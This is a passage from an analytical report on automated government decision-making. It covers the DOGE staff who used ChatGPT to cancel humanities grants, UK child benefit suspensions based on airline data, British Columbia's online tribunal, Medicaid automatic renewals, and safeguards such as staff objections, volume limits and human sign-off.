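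The State Department has not restored the visas it revoked, so students who leave the country must obtain new ones to return. SEVIS also keeps a permanent note of each termination. A policy issued on 26 April 2025 allows Homeland Security to end a student's record after the State Department revokes the visa. AIP reports that the mass terminations had not resumed by March 2026, but that the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas during 2025. The department said most of these followed encounters with the police. An association of universities has filed a suit that also challenges the visa revocations, and the government failed to have it dismissed (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*).

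### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and documentaries. The agency normally takes months to award a grant. Panels of outside experts grade the applications, staff make recommendations, an advisory council reviews them, and the chairman decides.

In early 2025 two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, reviewed grants made under President Biden. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who had worked in technology and had little experience of government, were looking for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The chatbot had to begin with yes or no and explain the answer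 in under 120 characters, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

The words "at all" made a yes likely. ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust. It also answered yes for new heating and ventilation at a museum, on the grounds that better-preserved collections would give diverse audiences more access. Fox testified that he had not defined DEI and did not know how the chatbot interpreted the term, the Miami Herald reported. The answers went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the endowment's own staff. The DOGE pair acknowledged that they had not examined any applications.

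Letters cancelling the grants went out from 1 April. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, wrote that the endowment was redirecting its money to serve the president's agenda. More broadly, the government cited two executive orders, one to end what it called radical and wasteful DEI programmes and one to cut costs. It was the largest mass termination in the endowment's history, according to *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026).

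It is unclear how much the chatbot affected which grants survived. The Verge Today's *Doge chatgpt grants canceled* (2026) reports that Fox and Cavanaugh worked to eliminate 97% of the endowment's grants. If so, there was little left for ChatGPT to sort. It was more useful for producing reasons, and CBS News reports that DOGE staff used it to help come up with rationales for ending grants. An expert panel would have needed a long time to write 1,400 reasoned assessments and might not have reached the desired conclusions.

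Three national scholarly associations and the Authors Guild were among those that sued. Judge Colleen McMahon blocked grant cancellations in July 2025 while the case continued, and the plaintiffs questioned the DOGE staff under oath. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional because they punished grantees for their viewpoint and used traits such as race and sex to disqualify projects. She also found that DOGE had no legal authority to make the decisions.

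The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, calling the chatbot "the Government’s chosen instrument", according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. By her reasoning, using a more accurate model or having a person read every application would also have violated the Constitution if the aim was to punish the same viewpoints.

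McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from spending the more than $100 million involved on anything else (Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026)). But she did not order immediate payment, and more than 13 months after the letters, grantees whose grants had been reinstated still had to wait for the money. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a related case about DEI grant cuts at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

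### Child benefit and airline records

Britain pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and with some exceptions the claimant must live in the UK. After HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, accepts a claim for a newborn, it may hear nothing more from the family until the child is 16. Payments to someone who has moved abroad can therefore continue for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to use travel data to find these people, expecting to save £366 million over five years.

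In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office returned the names of those who, according to airline data, had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. But the data recorded passengers' plans, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left. It could also show someone as still abroad if they had flown out and come back by ferry.

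HMRC knew about these weaknesses. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked the payroll tax system for signs that claimants still had jobs in Britain, and removed about an eighth of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence. It judged 61% of them ineligible.

For the full launch in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. Experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC thought the check too difficult for the temporary workers it used instead. A minister told the UK Parliament (2025) that the change was meant to streamline the process. Staff had agreed it at a workshop in May, without a formal risk assessment or a single senior official in charge. The search also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC did not notice until later. For travel to most European countries, people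 received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, up from six pages in the earlier letter.

Payments stopped as soon as HMRC opened an enquiry, and the parent had a month to prove residence. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made each decision. But without the payroll records, a temporary worker had little to examine besides the travel match, so the worker's sign-off could catch few of the errors.

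One family lost its payments after a child's seizure at the departure gate stopped them from flying, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The scheme caused particular trouble in Northern Ireland, where residents could fly out of Belfast, land in Dublin on the way home and drive across the border, leaving no record of their return.

### How many families were eligible

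By April 2026, HMRC had accepted that 59% of the 23,794 families were eligible, or had dropped their cases after checking payroll records. It had found 38% ineligible, and the remaining cases were still in progress.

| Outcome | Pilot | Full launch |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
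| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC made the payroll check before suspending anyone in the pilot, but in the full launch it restored a simpler version only after the suspensions. Running that version first would have spared about 5,300 families, but another 8,829 eligible families would still have temporarily lost their payments. The missing check accounts for less than two-fifths of the wrongful suspensions. The rest resulted from HMRC's practice, also used in the pilot, of suspending payments before asking families about their eligibility.

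The two columns are not fully comparable. After the complaints, HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone, without sending documents, so some ineligible parents may have been counted as eligible. But HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply to its letter, so the ineligible group may include parents who lived in Britain.

### The apology and the new process

Telephone calls, MPs and the press made the problems clear around mid-October 2025. HMRC still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its highest weekly number and more than a fifth of the total. It stopped at the end of the month and brought back the payroll check. In The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, a spokesperson said HMRC was "very sorry to those whose payments have been suspended incorrectly".

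By mid-November HMRC had settled 76% of the cases in which the family was eligible, and by the end of December it had settled 93%, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into 2026. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the scheme. It saved an estimated £60 million from these cases, less than half of what it had planned for the year.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, rising to 100 in April. Staff now check payroll records first, and the travel data includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel. Parents have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. The form is shorter, and parents can send evidence online. Someone who has moved abroad will now get at least one extra month of benefit, worth about £27 a week for a first child.

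### Why some reversals were faster

| | Student records | Humanities grants | Child benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the list | Police database | ChatGPT and agency staff | Airline data |
| Number affected | About 5,500 | More than 1,400 | 23,794 |
| Staff and time | 10 to 20 employees and contractors, two to three weeks of matching | Two DOGE staff, by 1 April | Temporary staff, about three months |
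| What officials skipped | Notice, a chance to answer and a legal ground | Reading applications and expert review | Payroll check and a chance to answer first |
| Time until wider relief | About four weeks | Nearly four months | About three months |
| Position in 2026 | Records restored, visas still revoked | Letters unlawful, no immediate payment ordered | Restarted with prior notice |

The students benefited because their universities could see their records. Bushireddy heard within a day, while some Australians learned of a Robodebt demand only when a debt collector called. Because the terminations came in large batches with nearly identical wording, lawyers could recognise a pattern and reuse their arguments. They could also ask for a temporary restraining order, which stops the government's action before the court decides the whole case. By contrast, each tribunal ruling against Robodebt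 had changed only one person's debt.

Another probable reason for the difference in speed is that some actions are cheaper to undo than others. Restoring a student's record costs almost nothing. Restoring the grants ties up more than $100 million, and ending Robodebt meant giving back money that ministers had already counted as savings. HMRC had to pay arrears, but it could clear thousands of families using payroll data it already held.

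Cost does not explain what happened to the visas, however. The government used the same list of students to terminate records, which judges could review, and to revoke visas, which it says judges cannot review. It restored the records within weeks but had still not restored the visas a year later, although reinstating a visa need not be expensive either. This is fairly strong evidence that the court orders mattered.

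HMRC changed course without a court order, after reporters found families whose innocence was obvious and Parliament's Treasury Committee took up the matter. Ministers had little reason to defend suspending payments to parents who had never left. The grant cancellations, by contrast, carried out a policy the administration openly supported, so publicity alone was unlikely to reverse them. The plaintiffs needed more than a year of litigation, which few individual scholars could have paid for without an association.

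The judge in Bushireddy's case noted that only students who could afford to sue had done so. US privacy law lets citizens and permanent residents, but not foreign students, go to court over errors in government records. In Britain, HMRC had wrongly stopped payments to more than 14,000 families, but it offered compensation only to parents who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, an average of about £63.

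## When automation makes the procedure itself cheaper

The payroll check in Britain's child benefit scheme spared thousands of families from having to prove their eligibility. Two larger programmes, a Canadian online tribunal and the renewal of American public health insurance, also use software to hear or grant claims more cheaply. They are the strongest evidence against the view that automation always displaces procedure.

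### British Columbia's online tribunal

Since 2016 the Canadian province of British Columbia has had an online tribunal for small legal disputes. It covers claims of up to C$5,000, quarrels in condominium buildings, some vehicle accident claims, and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Most cases are between private parties, although people also use it to challenge the province's public insurer over accident benefits. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, an ordinary case can go through four stages:

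1. The person answers simple questions on a free, anonymous website called the Solution Explorer. It gives them legal information and template letters, and supplies the right form if they want to make a claim.
2. Once the other side has responded, the two can negotiate on a private online platform.
3. If they can't agree, a case manager tries to help them settle. The tribunal can turn a settlement into an order that the courts will enforce.
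4. If that fails, a tribunal member considers the evidence and arguments, usually in writing but sometimes at a video hearing, and makes a binding decision.

People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and a quarter of those sessions led to a claim. The tribunal suggests that many of the other users solved their problem themselves, but some may have given up. The tribunal received 8,806 new claims and closed 6,928 disputes that year.

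| How the dispute ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement or withdrawal | 3,740 | 54% |
| Final decision by a tribunal member | 1,598 | 23% |
| Default, or failure to follow the rules | 1,097 | 16% |
| Tribunal declined to resolve it | 286 | 4% |
| Outside the tribunal's powers | 207 | 3% |

People who don't settle can still ask for a final decision, so the small share of final decisions is not a sign of crowding out. But a long wait could push some people to accept a poor settlement.

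As with Robodebt and MiDAS, someone who does not reply usually loses. The tribunal made 1,009 decisions against people who had not responded to a claim. But it granted 73 of the 83 requests to reopen these cases that it ruled on that year, generally because the person had never received the notice. Defaults and rule breaches also fell from 39% of small claims in 2018/19 to 22%.

The courts can also correct the tribunal. In a 2024 case, the tribunal had ordered a condominium owner to undo alterations that the owner said the building's council president had approved. The province's Supreme Court sent the case back because the tribunal had not properly considered whether it needed more than written arguments to decide if the president had approved them. The court said an oral hearing may be necessary when people represent themselves, even if nobody asks for one.

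The tribunal is cheap for the people who use it. They don't need to hire a lawyer or travel, and anyone can respond to a claim online for free. How much the province saves is less clear. Each dispute costs about C$2,109, almost the same as three years earlier, and fees cover only 4% of the total. Salaries account for 83% of spending, since people still do most of the work after the first stage.

Staffing at the Civil Resolution Tribunal has not kept up with demand. Annual claims grew by 66% in three years while spending rose by 18%, and AI that helps people write claims may add to the load. The average time to close a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 277 in 2024/25, and 8,044 cases were still open at the end of that year. In the tribunal's surveys, the share of people who thought it had handled their dispute in good time fell from 67% to 51%, although 80% still felt it had treated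 them fairly. Only 4% of those invited replied, and most respondents were claimants. The tribunal was still trying to shorten its delays in mid-2026, according to its *Participant Survey* (2026).

Claims about intimate images show that a full decision can be quick when staff give it priority. A case manager helps the applicant from the start. 69% of these cases reached a final decision, and they took 58 days on average, but there were only 148.

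### Renewing health insurance from existing records

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and a related programme, CHIP, covers children whose families earn slightly too much for it. States run both and must periodically check that members still qualify. They must first try to do this using information they already have, a process called ex parte renewal. The National Association of Medicaid Directors says this information can include a member's case file, state wage or tax records and federal databases. If the records confirm that someone is eligible, the state renews their coverage without asking them to do anything. If not, the state asks for more information, usually on a form, and anyone who does not respond can lose their coverage.

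Robodebt compared records similar to those used in ex parte renewals, but treated a mismatch as a reason to demand money. In an ex parte renewal, the state acts on the records alone only if they favour the member. If a wage record is out of date, the state may pay to insure someone who no longer qualifies, but nobody receives a debt notice. The state can also bear the cost of that mistake more easily than a person can cope with losing their health insurance.

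In May 2026, 5.7 million people were due for renewal, according to the *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency in charge of Medicaid. States renewed 48% from existing records and another 20% after they returned a form. They dropped 5% whose forms showed they were ineligible and 15% for procedural reasons such as missing paperwork. Another 13% were still waiting at the end of the month. States therefore dropped three times as many people for procedural reasons as for ineligibility. Of the people whom states could not renew from existing records, nearly three in ten lost coverage for procedural reasons. Some of them no longer qualified, but the figures do not show how many.

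The share renewed from existing records ranged from 7% to 82% across states. Some of this work is still manual. In the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025), 29 states said their systems did more than half of these renewals automatically.

The best evidence of what ex parte renewal achieves comes from California and New Hampshire, which suddenly did less of it in 2025. States could not remove people from Medicaid during the pandemic, and when normal checks resumed in 2023, temporary federal waivers let states use more kinds of data, such as records showing that someone had qualified for food assistance. Several waivers expired on 30 June 2025. States could keep many of the same methods permanently, but California and New Hampshire dropped most of them. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families'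 *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) compares the quarters before and after the waivers expired.

| | California, before | California, after | New Hampshire, before | New Hampshire, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed from existing records | 78.0% | 35.7% | 74.4% | 26.8% |
| Renewed by any method | 90.8% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 64.2% |
| Share of removals that were procedural | 65.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 83.8% |

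No other state's ex parte rate fell by more than 10 percentage points, so the change of method is the most likely explanation. It is unlikely that a fifth of members stopped qualifying within three months, though the forms may have revealed that some of the people who lost coverage had been ineligible all along. A form gives people a chance to answer, but for someone the state could have approved from its own records, it only adds a risk of losing coverage.

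Evidence from other states supports the same conclusion. A *Health Affairs* study found that federal help with automating renewals in 2023 and 2024 increased renewals and reduced procedural denials, according to TechTarget. Texas made less use of existing data than any other state. The advocacy coalition Cover Texas Now reports in *Medicaid "Unwinding" Data Show Persistent Delays for Families* that by early 2024 the state had dropped 1.2 million people for procedural reasons, twice as many as it had confirmed to be ineligible.

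Errors in these systems can hurt members. In 2023 federal officials found that about 30 states were testing eligibility by household instead of by person, so a child who still qualified could miss automatic renewal because of a parent's income. Nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, got their coverage back. Anyone the software cannot renew depends on an overstretched office. In a typical state, the share of renewals that staff had not finished on time rose from 4.3% in the second quarter of 2025 to 7% in early 2026.

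### The case for AI in mass decisions

The tribunal and the renewal systems mostly use fixed rules and databases. The law professor Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could improve a much wider range of government decisions. The argument starts from how little process people get now. The US Social Security Administration decides millions of disability claims a year, and a person it refuses may get only a form letter that cites obscure rules. If that is typical, AI would often replace a form letter rather than a careful hearing.

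Caputo suggests that AI could make first decisions more accurate by finding evidence that officials missed and by comparing similar cases. It could also write a specific explanation for each refusal, for example that the medical evidence did not rule out desk work, and list what the claimant would need to show on appeal. People who cannot afford a lawyer could use the same system to learn about deadlines and procedures. Caputo connects this with the Mathews test, since a claimant who understands a refusal is more likely to spot a mistake in it.

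Caputo also argues that software is easier to correct than staff. A court ruling that overturns one examiner's decision may not change that examiner's other cases, whereas a correction to a shared system affects everyone. But an agency can keep a correction from reaching everyone, as Human Services did under Robodebt by correcting the error only for people who appealed.

To let outsiders check an AI system, Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier", which would become part of the official record of any decision that relied on it. The dossier would record:

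- what the system does, whether staff review its output, and how often they overrule it
- where its data comes from, and how accurate it is for different groups
- how the agency tested it for failures and will monitor it in use
- what has changed since its launch, and which officials are responsible for it

If an update significantly changed the results or the reasons for them, the agency would have to announce and explain it.

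Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", judges would ask whether the agency had tested the model to a set standard and had someone independent verify the results, instead of evaluating the model themselves. If the agency had done both, they would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, but a claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

The dossier would probably have helped people who received Robodebt demands, because Human Services would have had to put on the record its own 2014 analysis, which had shown that averaging was unreliable. Deference to audits is riskier, because the Ombudsman's 2017 report was in effect an outside audit and it wrongly accepted the scheme's rules. Caputo would leave legal questions to the courts, so a judge could still have ruled against averaging. But an official presumption in the government's favour would have made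 the Ombudsman's report even more useful to ministers.

Caputo says the plan would fail, and the dossier would only add to the paperwork, if the cost of auditing grew as fast as the complexity of the systems. Caputo also warns that a language model can give a convincing reason that played no part in the decision, so someone has to check its explanations against the file and similar cases.

The two programmes support parts of this argument. Medicaid renewals show that better use of data can prevent wrongful losses of coverage, and the Solution Explorer shows that software can guide people through a legal process. But the tribunal's backlog suggests that making appeals easier could add to delays, because somebody still has to decide them.

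### Whether institutions need people who argue

In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that even the best software would leave a political problem, because liberal democracy depends on officials who argue with each other, question their superiors and delay decisions they oppose. Software carries out its instructions, and isolated workers who click "approve" provide only formal control. Better software worsens the problem in one respect, because governments will find it harder to resist using it. Livermore accepts that some tasks can tolerate more automation, possibly including public purchasing in a country with a corruption problem. He worries more about automating disability benefits, because a caseworker can respond to a claimant's experience in ways that a program may not.

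The Canadian tribunal largely avoids this problem. Its software gives the two sides a place to argue, a case manager joins if they get stuck, and a court can overrule the result. Medicaid renewal removes caseworkers from many decisions, but few members would want to argue with someone to keep their insurance. The extra friction in California and New Hampshire mostly burdened members, whereas Livermore defends friction that restrains officials.

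Livermore's objection is stronger when a government wants to use the same system more harshly. Some of Michigan's staff had been reluctant to find fraud, and MiDAS made their reluctance irrelevant. If a state programmed its renewal software to end coverage whenever two records disagreed, there might be no caseworker in a position to object.

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue more broadly in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI weakens institutions even when it works as intended, and they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". In their view, people lose the skills they hand over to machines, automated choices leave fewer occasions for reflection and disagreement, and people who deal with machines have less contact with each other.

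Neither programme is a good test of this prediction, because Hartzog and Silbey focus mainly on newer predictive and generative AI. But the tribunal shows that an institution can automate part of its work and still invest in expertise and human contact. It had 25 case managers in March 2025, up from 15 three years earlier. Its members meet every two weeks to discuss recent case law, and it has begun reorganising its staff into groups that each specialise in one type of dispute.

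Medicaid callers often struggle to reach a person. Callers in Hawaii waited an average of more than three hours in early 2026, and in 13 states people abandoned more than a fifth of calls, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families. Automatic renewal spares many members that wait. Even so, Hartzog and Silbey identify a real danger. A state that renews four-fifths of its members automatically may keep too few experienced staff to handle the rest, or to cope with a rule change that requires many more people to renew by form.

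### What governments do with the savings

From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to prove that they work or qualify for an exemption, and renew their coverage every six months instead of once a year. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, a survey by the health research organisation KFF, suggests that states could reduce the burden by using food assistance data.

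Suppose a state has 100,000 of these adults. If it can renew 36% from existing records, roughly California's later rate, it must send 64,000 forms a year. At California's earlier rate of 78%, it sends only 22,000. But checking everyone twice a year at the higher rate doubles that to 44,000, which erases more than half of the reduction. The work requirement would probably add more forms, because wage records may not show how many hours someone worked.

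Automation's effect on due process depends on whether the government spends the savings on better procedures for hearing people or on checking and acting against them more often. Michigan's unemployment agency used its new software to bring more fraud cases with fewer staff. British Columbia hired more case managers, but too few for the number of people who wanted to be heard.

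## What the cases share, where they differ and which safeguards worked

In British Columbia's tribunal and the Medicaid renewals, software made procedure cheaper. In most of the other cases, officials used a fast option to avoid a procedure or to postpone it until after they had acted.

| Case | Fast option | Procedure displaced | Who bore the errors | Who stopped or limited it | How long that took | Did the change last? |
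|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air strikes | Armed drones | Capture and trial, for some senior suspects | People killed by mistake, bystanders | Presidents, by their own guidance | About 12 years | No, loosened in 2017 and 2025 |
| Boat strikes | Missiles | Boarding, search and prosecution | Boat crews | Nobody | Still going after 15 months | No change yet |
| Lavender | Software ranking | Building a case against each man | Wrongly listed men, families, neighbours | The army, reportedly to save bombs | Weeks | Unclear |
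| Robodebt | Income averaging | An officer's enquiries | Welfare recipients | A Federal Court case | Over four years | Yes, for averaging |
| Michigan fraud findings | MiDAS | An examiner's judgement | Benefit claimants | The agency, after staff warnings | 22 months | Yes |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Risk model, suspicion of whole groups | Weighing each family's case | Parents | Journalists, MPs, the Council of State | About six years | Yes, but compensation is unfinished |
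| Risk scores | A computed grade | Little, except parole in Louisiana | Defendants, prisoners | Judges who overrode the score | From the start | Mostly |
| Student records | Police database search | Notice and a legal ground | Foreign students | Federal courts | About four weeks | For records, not visas |
| Humanities grants | ChatGPT | Expert review | Scholars, museums | A federal court | Nearly four months | Letters unlawful, payment not ordered |
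| UK child benefit | Airline data | Payroll check, chance to answer | Families living in Britain | Press, MPs, then HMRC | About three months | Yes, restarted with notice |

Changes made by courts and legislatures have mostly lasted, while presidents replaced each other's guidance on air strikes within a few years. An agency can also end a pause it imposed on itself. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that Australia's job-seeker penalties returned in October 2026, more than two years after the department began suspending them over faulty software.

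### How volume shifts the burden of proof

In the clearest cases, such as Robodebt and the student terminations, the number of decisions rose first. An agency that opens 50 times as many files without a matching increase in staff needs a way to close files that nobody has read. The usual way is to decide against people who do not reply. Human Services in Australia raised a debt against them, Michigan's agency found that they had committed fraud, and HMRC concluded that the family had left the country. Such a rule can determine the outcome of more cases than the software's calculations do, since about 60% of the people in Robodebt's 2015 test did not respond. Any review then comes after the agency has acted, because it has no reason to look at the file again unless the person complains.

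Not every case followed this sequence. Dutch parents already had to prove their costs before the tax office had a risk model, and American judges still hold a hearing before they use a score. For most people killed in air strikes, there was no review afterwards either.

### Whether anyone can undo the harm

The cases differ most in whether the harm is reversible. An administrator can quickly restore a student's record, and a tax office can pay overdue child benefit. But refunds did not return the homes that some Dutch families had lost, and no court can reverse a missile strike.

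A reversible harm may also become permanent while someone waits for a review. Eldridge's disability payments could have resumed at any point, but his family lost its house while he waited for a hearing. Acting first and reviewing later is therefore tolerable when the loss is small and the appeal is quick. It is a poor arrangement when someone stands to lose their only income, and only a review beforehand can help when the decision is to kill someone.

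### A clear legal basis

A legislature can require a statute before an agency automates a type of decision, which forces ministers to explain the method in public. Robodebt is the best evidence for this safeguard. Officials knew the plan needed legislation but avoided asking Parliament for it, and the Federal Court later rejected averaged debts because they had no legal basis. Judges also ruled for the students partly because a dismissed charge was not a legal ground for ending their status.

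Lawful decisions can still be inaccurate, though. No court found that HMRC lacked the power to suspend child benefit, and Dutch judges believed for a decade that the law required full repayment. Requiring a statute also delays useful automation. A legislature could avoid much of that delay by requiring one only for decisions that take something away, so systems that renew people's health insurance would not need one.

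### No effect until an appeal is heard

If a decision takes effect only after the person has answered or appealed, a mistake takes up their time but doesn't interrupt their income. The benefit for one child is about £117 a month, so a rough estimate from HMRC's figures is that paying for another month to all 9,010 families later found ineligible would have cost the government about £1.1 million, or somewhat more because some have several children. That is less than 2% of the £60 million HMRC estimated it saved. With that wait, most of the 14,156 eligible families would have kept their payments without a break.

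Holding off until an appeal is decided takes longer than holding off until the person replies. The majority in *Mathews v. Eldridge* expected nearly everyone to appeal if payments continued until the decision, and AI has since made appeals easier to write. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If the queue is long enough, people who really owe money could keep it for years. Germany accepts some of this delay, since an objection there normally suspends an official order, with exceptions for taxes and urgent measures. HMRC's new process is a cheaper compromise that gives parents a month to reply before payments stop.

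A delay only helps people who know about it. Many of Michigan's claimants never saw the notice in their old online accounts.

### The burden of proof on the agency

When the agency has to prove its case, people do not end up owing money just because they failed to reply. Australian officers worked this way before Robodebt, and American states must likewise ask Medicaid members for information before ending their coverage. Requiring the agency to prove its case would probably have prevented more wrong decisions in Robodebt and in Michigan than any other safeguard, because so many decisions in both schemes were made against people who did not or could not answer.

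The drawback is that some people who were overpaid will keep the money because the records are gone. That seems fair when the agency waited five years to ask. The objection is stronger for current payments, because HMRC cannot easily prove where a family lives if the family ignores its letters. In that case, the agency could reasonably stop paying after a proper warning, as long as it restores the money when the family responds.

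### Compensation for errors

In the invented example of 100 files, compensation made careful checking cheaper than automated demands. Compensation can have that effect only if officials expect to pay it, and none of the cases offers good evidence that they expected to. HMRC had compensated very few families by April 2026. The Federal Court approved Robodebt's larger settlement almost 11 years after the scheme began. By then, the officials who had counted the savings were no longer responsible for the budget. In Michigan, people had to litigate for seven years to establish that they could sue for damages.

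The Dutch government pays each victim at least €30,000, which gets them some money without an argument over each loss. These payments have also made the scandal extremely expensive, which may deter future governments, but they came too late to protect these families. An agency would have a stronger incentive to avoid mistakes if it automatically had to pay for them from its own budget in the year it made them. None of the governments in these cases has tried that.

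### Test cases that bind the agency

One appeal can protect thousands of people if the agency has to apply the result to everyone. Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the outside tribunal. People first had to go through two internal reviews, and the department often avoided issuing the formal decision that would have let them appeal. Even so, tribunal members ruled against the scheme in around 210 cases, and the government did not appeal any of them.

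Australia has since created the Administrative Review Tribunal, whose president can send an important case to a senior panel. Other members must take the panel's rulings into account. The president can also report a systemic fault to ministers, department heads and an advisory council. The department then has three months to tell the council what it has done, although nobody can force it to fix the problem.

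Carney describes an early test that went fairly well. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal found that officials had apparently assigned someone's earnings to the wrong fortnights, and the government suspended recovery of similar debts. The new tribunal reported the problem to the advisory council, which declined to investigate. A test case is easier to ignore when thousands of payments depend on the faulty rule. Britain's government, by contrast, refused to change Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age, after adverse findings on a similar problem, and argued successfully that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

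This safeguard also works only if somebody brings a case. The tribunal did not discover that Australia's job-seeker penalties had been unlawful since 2022. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people will accept automated government only if they can get a credible second look at its decisions. The remedies Abiri wants would correct both the outcome and the rule behind it, whereas the Robodebt tribunal cases corrected only the outcome.

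### Officials who can object

Staff often knew about the errors before judges did. Michigan's agency switched off automated fraud findings after employees warned its director. But Dutch managers did nothing about Sandra Palmen's memo, and Australian officials left the law firm's opinion in draft. The warnings were similar, so the outcome depended on whether the person who received one was willing to act.

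Budgets can make managers unwilling to act on legal objections. Carney cites Jacob Priergaard's research on the division between Australia's two departments. Human Services delivered welfare but did not set the policy, so it could offer savings only by making its service cheaper or enforcing the rules harder. Accepting a lawyer's objection to averaging would therefore have put those savings at risk. Staff need a way to take objections past managers with that kind of interest, such as to an ombudsman or a minister. Australian officials now have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, but he already had strong powers during Robodebt and did not fully use them.

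A caseworker also needs the power to change a wrong result. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), by Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian Parliament, describes a system in which caseworkers lacked that power. An assessor examines an older person who needs care at home and enters the findings into a program, which determines the level of support. When the paper came out in March 2026, neither the assessor nor a later reviewer could override the program. A reviewer could only assess the person again and re-enter the answers, and the review could take up to 90 days. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government agreed to allow changes, but only where a result was "clearly incorrect", according to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

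### Limits on volume

The safeguards discussed so far apply to one decision at a time. In *Search and Seizure Budgets*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023) propose giving each police department a fixed total number of searches and seizures for a given period. A department could ask for more if it showed a real need. The allowance could rise with the crime rate, and a department could save unused searches or borrow from the next period's allowance.

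They argue that the usual requirement, a reason to suspect the particular person, has become too easy to meet, because so much everyday conduct is a crime that police can nearly always find one. Requiring a judge's approval for each search may not slow police down much either. The article cites a 2018 newspaper report that Utah judges approved more than half of the search warrants submitted in a year in less than three minutes each. Cutting police funding would not reliably reduce searches, because a department can spend what remains on cheaper ways to carry them out. A limit on the number of searches would still hold when searches become cheaper. They also support such a limit with the history of the Fourth Amendment, which was a reaction to British officers' sweeping search powers in the colonies.

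Expense used to protect people by limiting the number of cases, and the proposal would set such a limit in a written rule. For the police this is still only a proposal, but HMRC did something similar when it restarted its scheme with 50 enquiries a week and then 100. The number of people wrongly affected before anyone notices a fault is roughly the weekly volume multiplied by the error rate and the number of weeks. Suppose that 59% of the families are eligible, as in the first launch, and that the fault takes ten weeks to discover. At 100 enquiries a week, 590 eligible families would be affected, compared with almost 31,000 at HMRC's peak rate of 5,240 a week.

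A limit doesn't protect the people who are targeted within it. A department might also use up its limit on the easiest targets, and a council worried about crime could approve every request to raise it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept that such limits are not a complete solution. Welfare agencies may do best to use a limit temporarily, while they measure how often a new system is wrong.

### What experiments show about human sign-off

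The most popular safeguard is human sign-off. In Chaney's survey of 761 constituents, nearly 85% wanted human oversight of every automated decision. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether this safeguard works.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight, some with a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, students with the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Many also followed a wrong instruction from the computer when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

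Officials may behave differently from students in a simulator. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 people, including 1,345 civil servants, for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because the childcare scandal had just made them wary of stereotyping.

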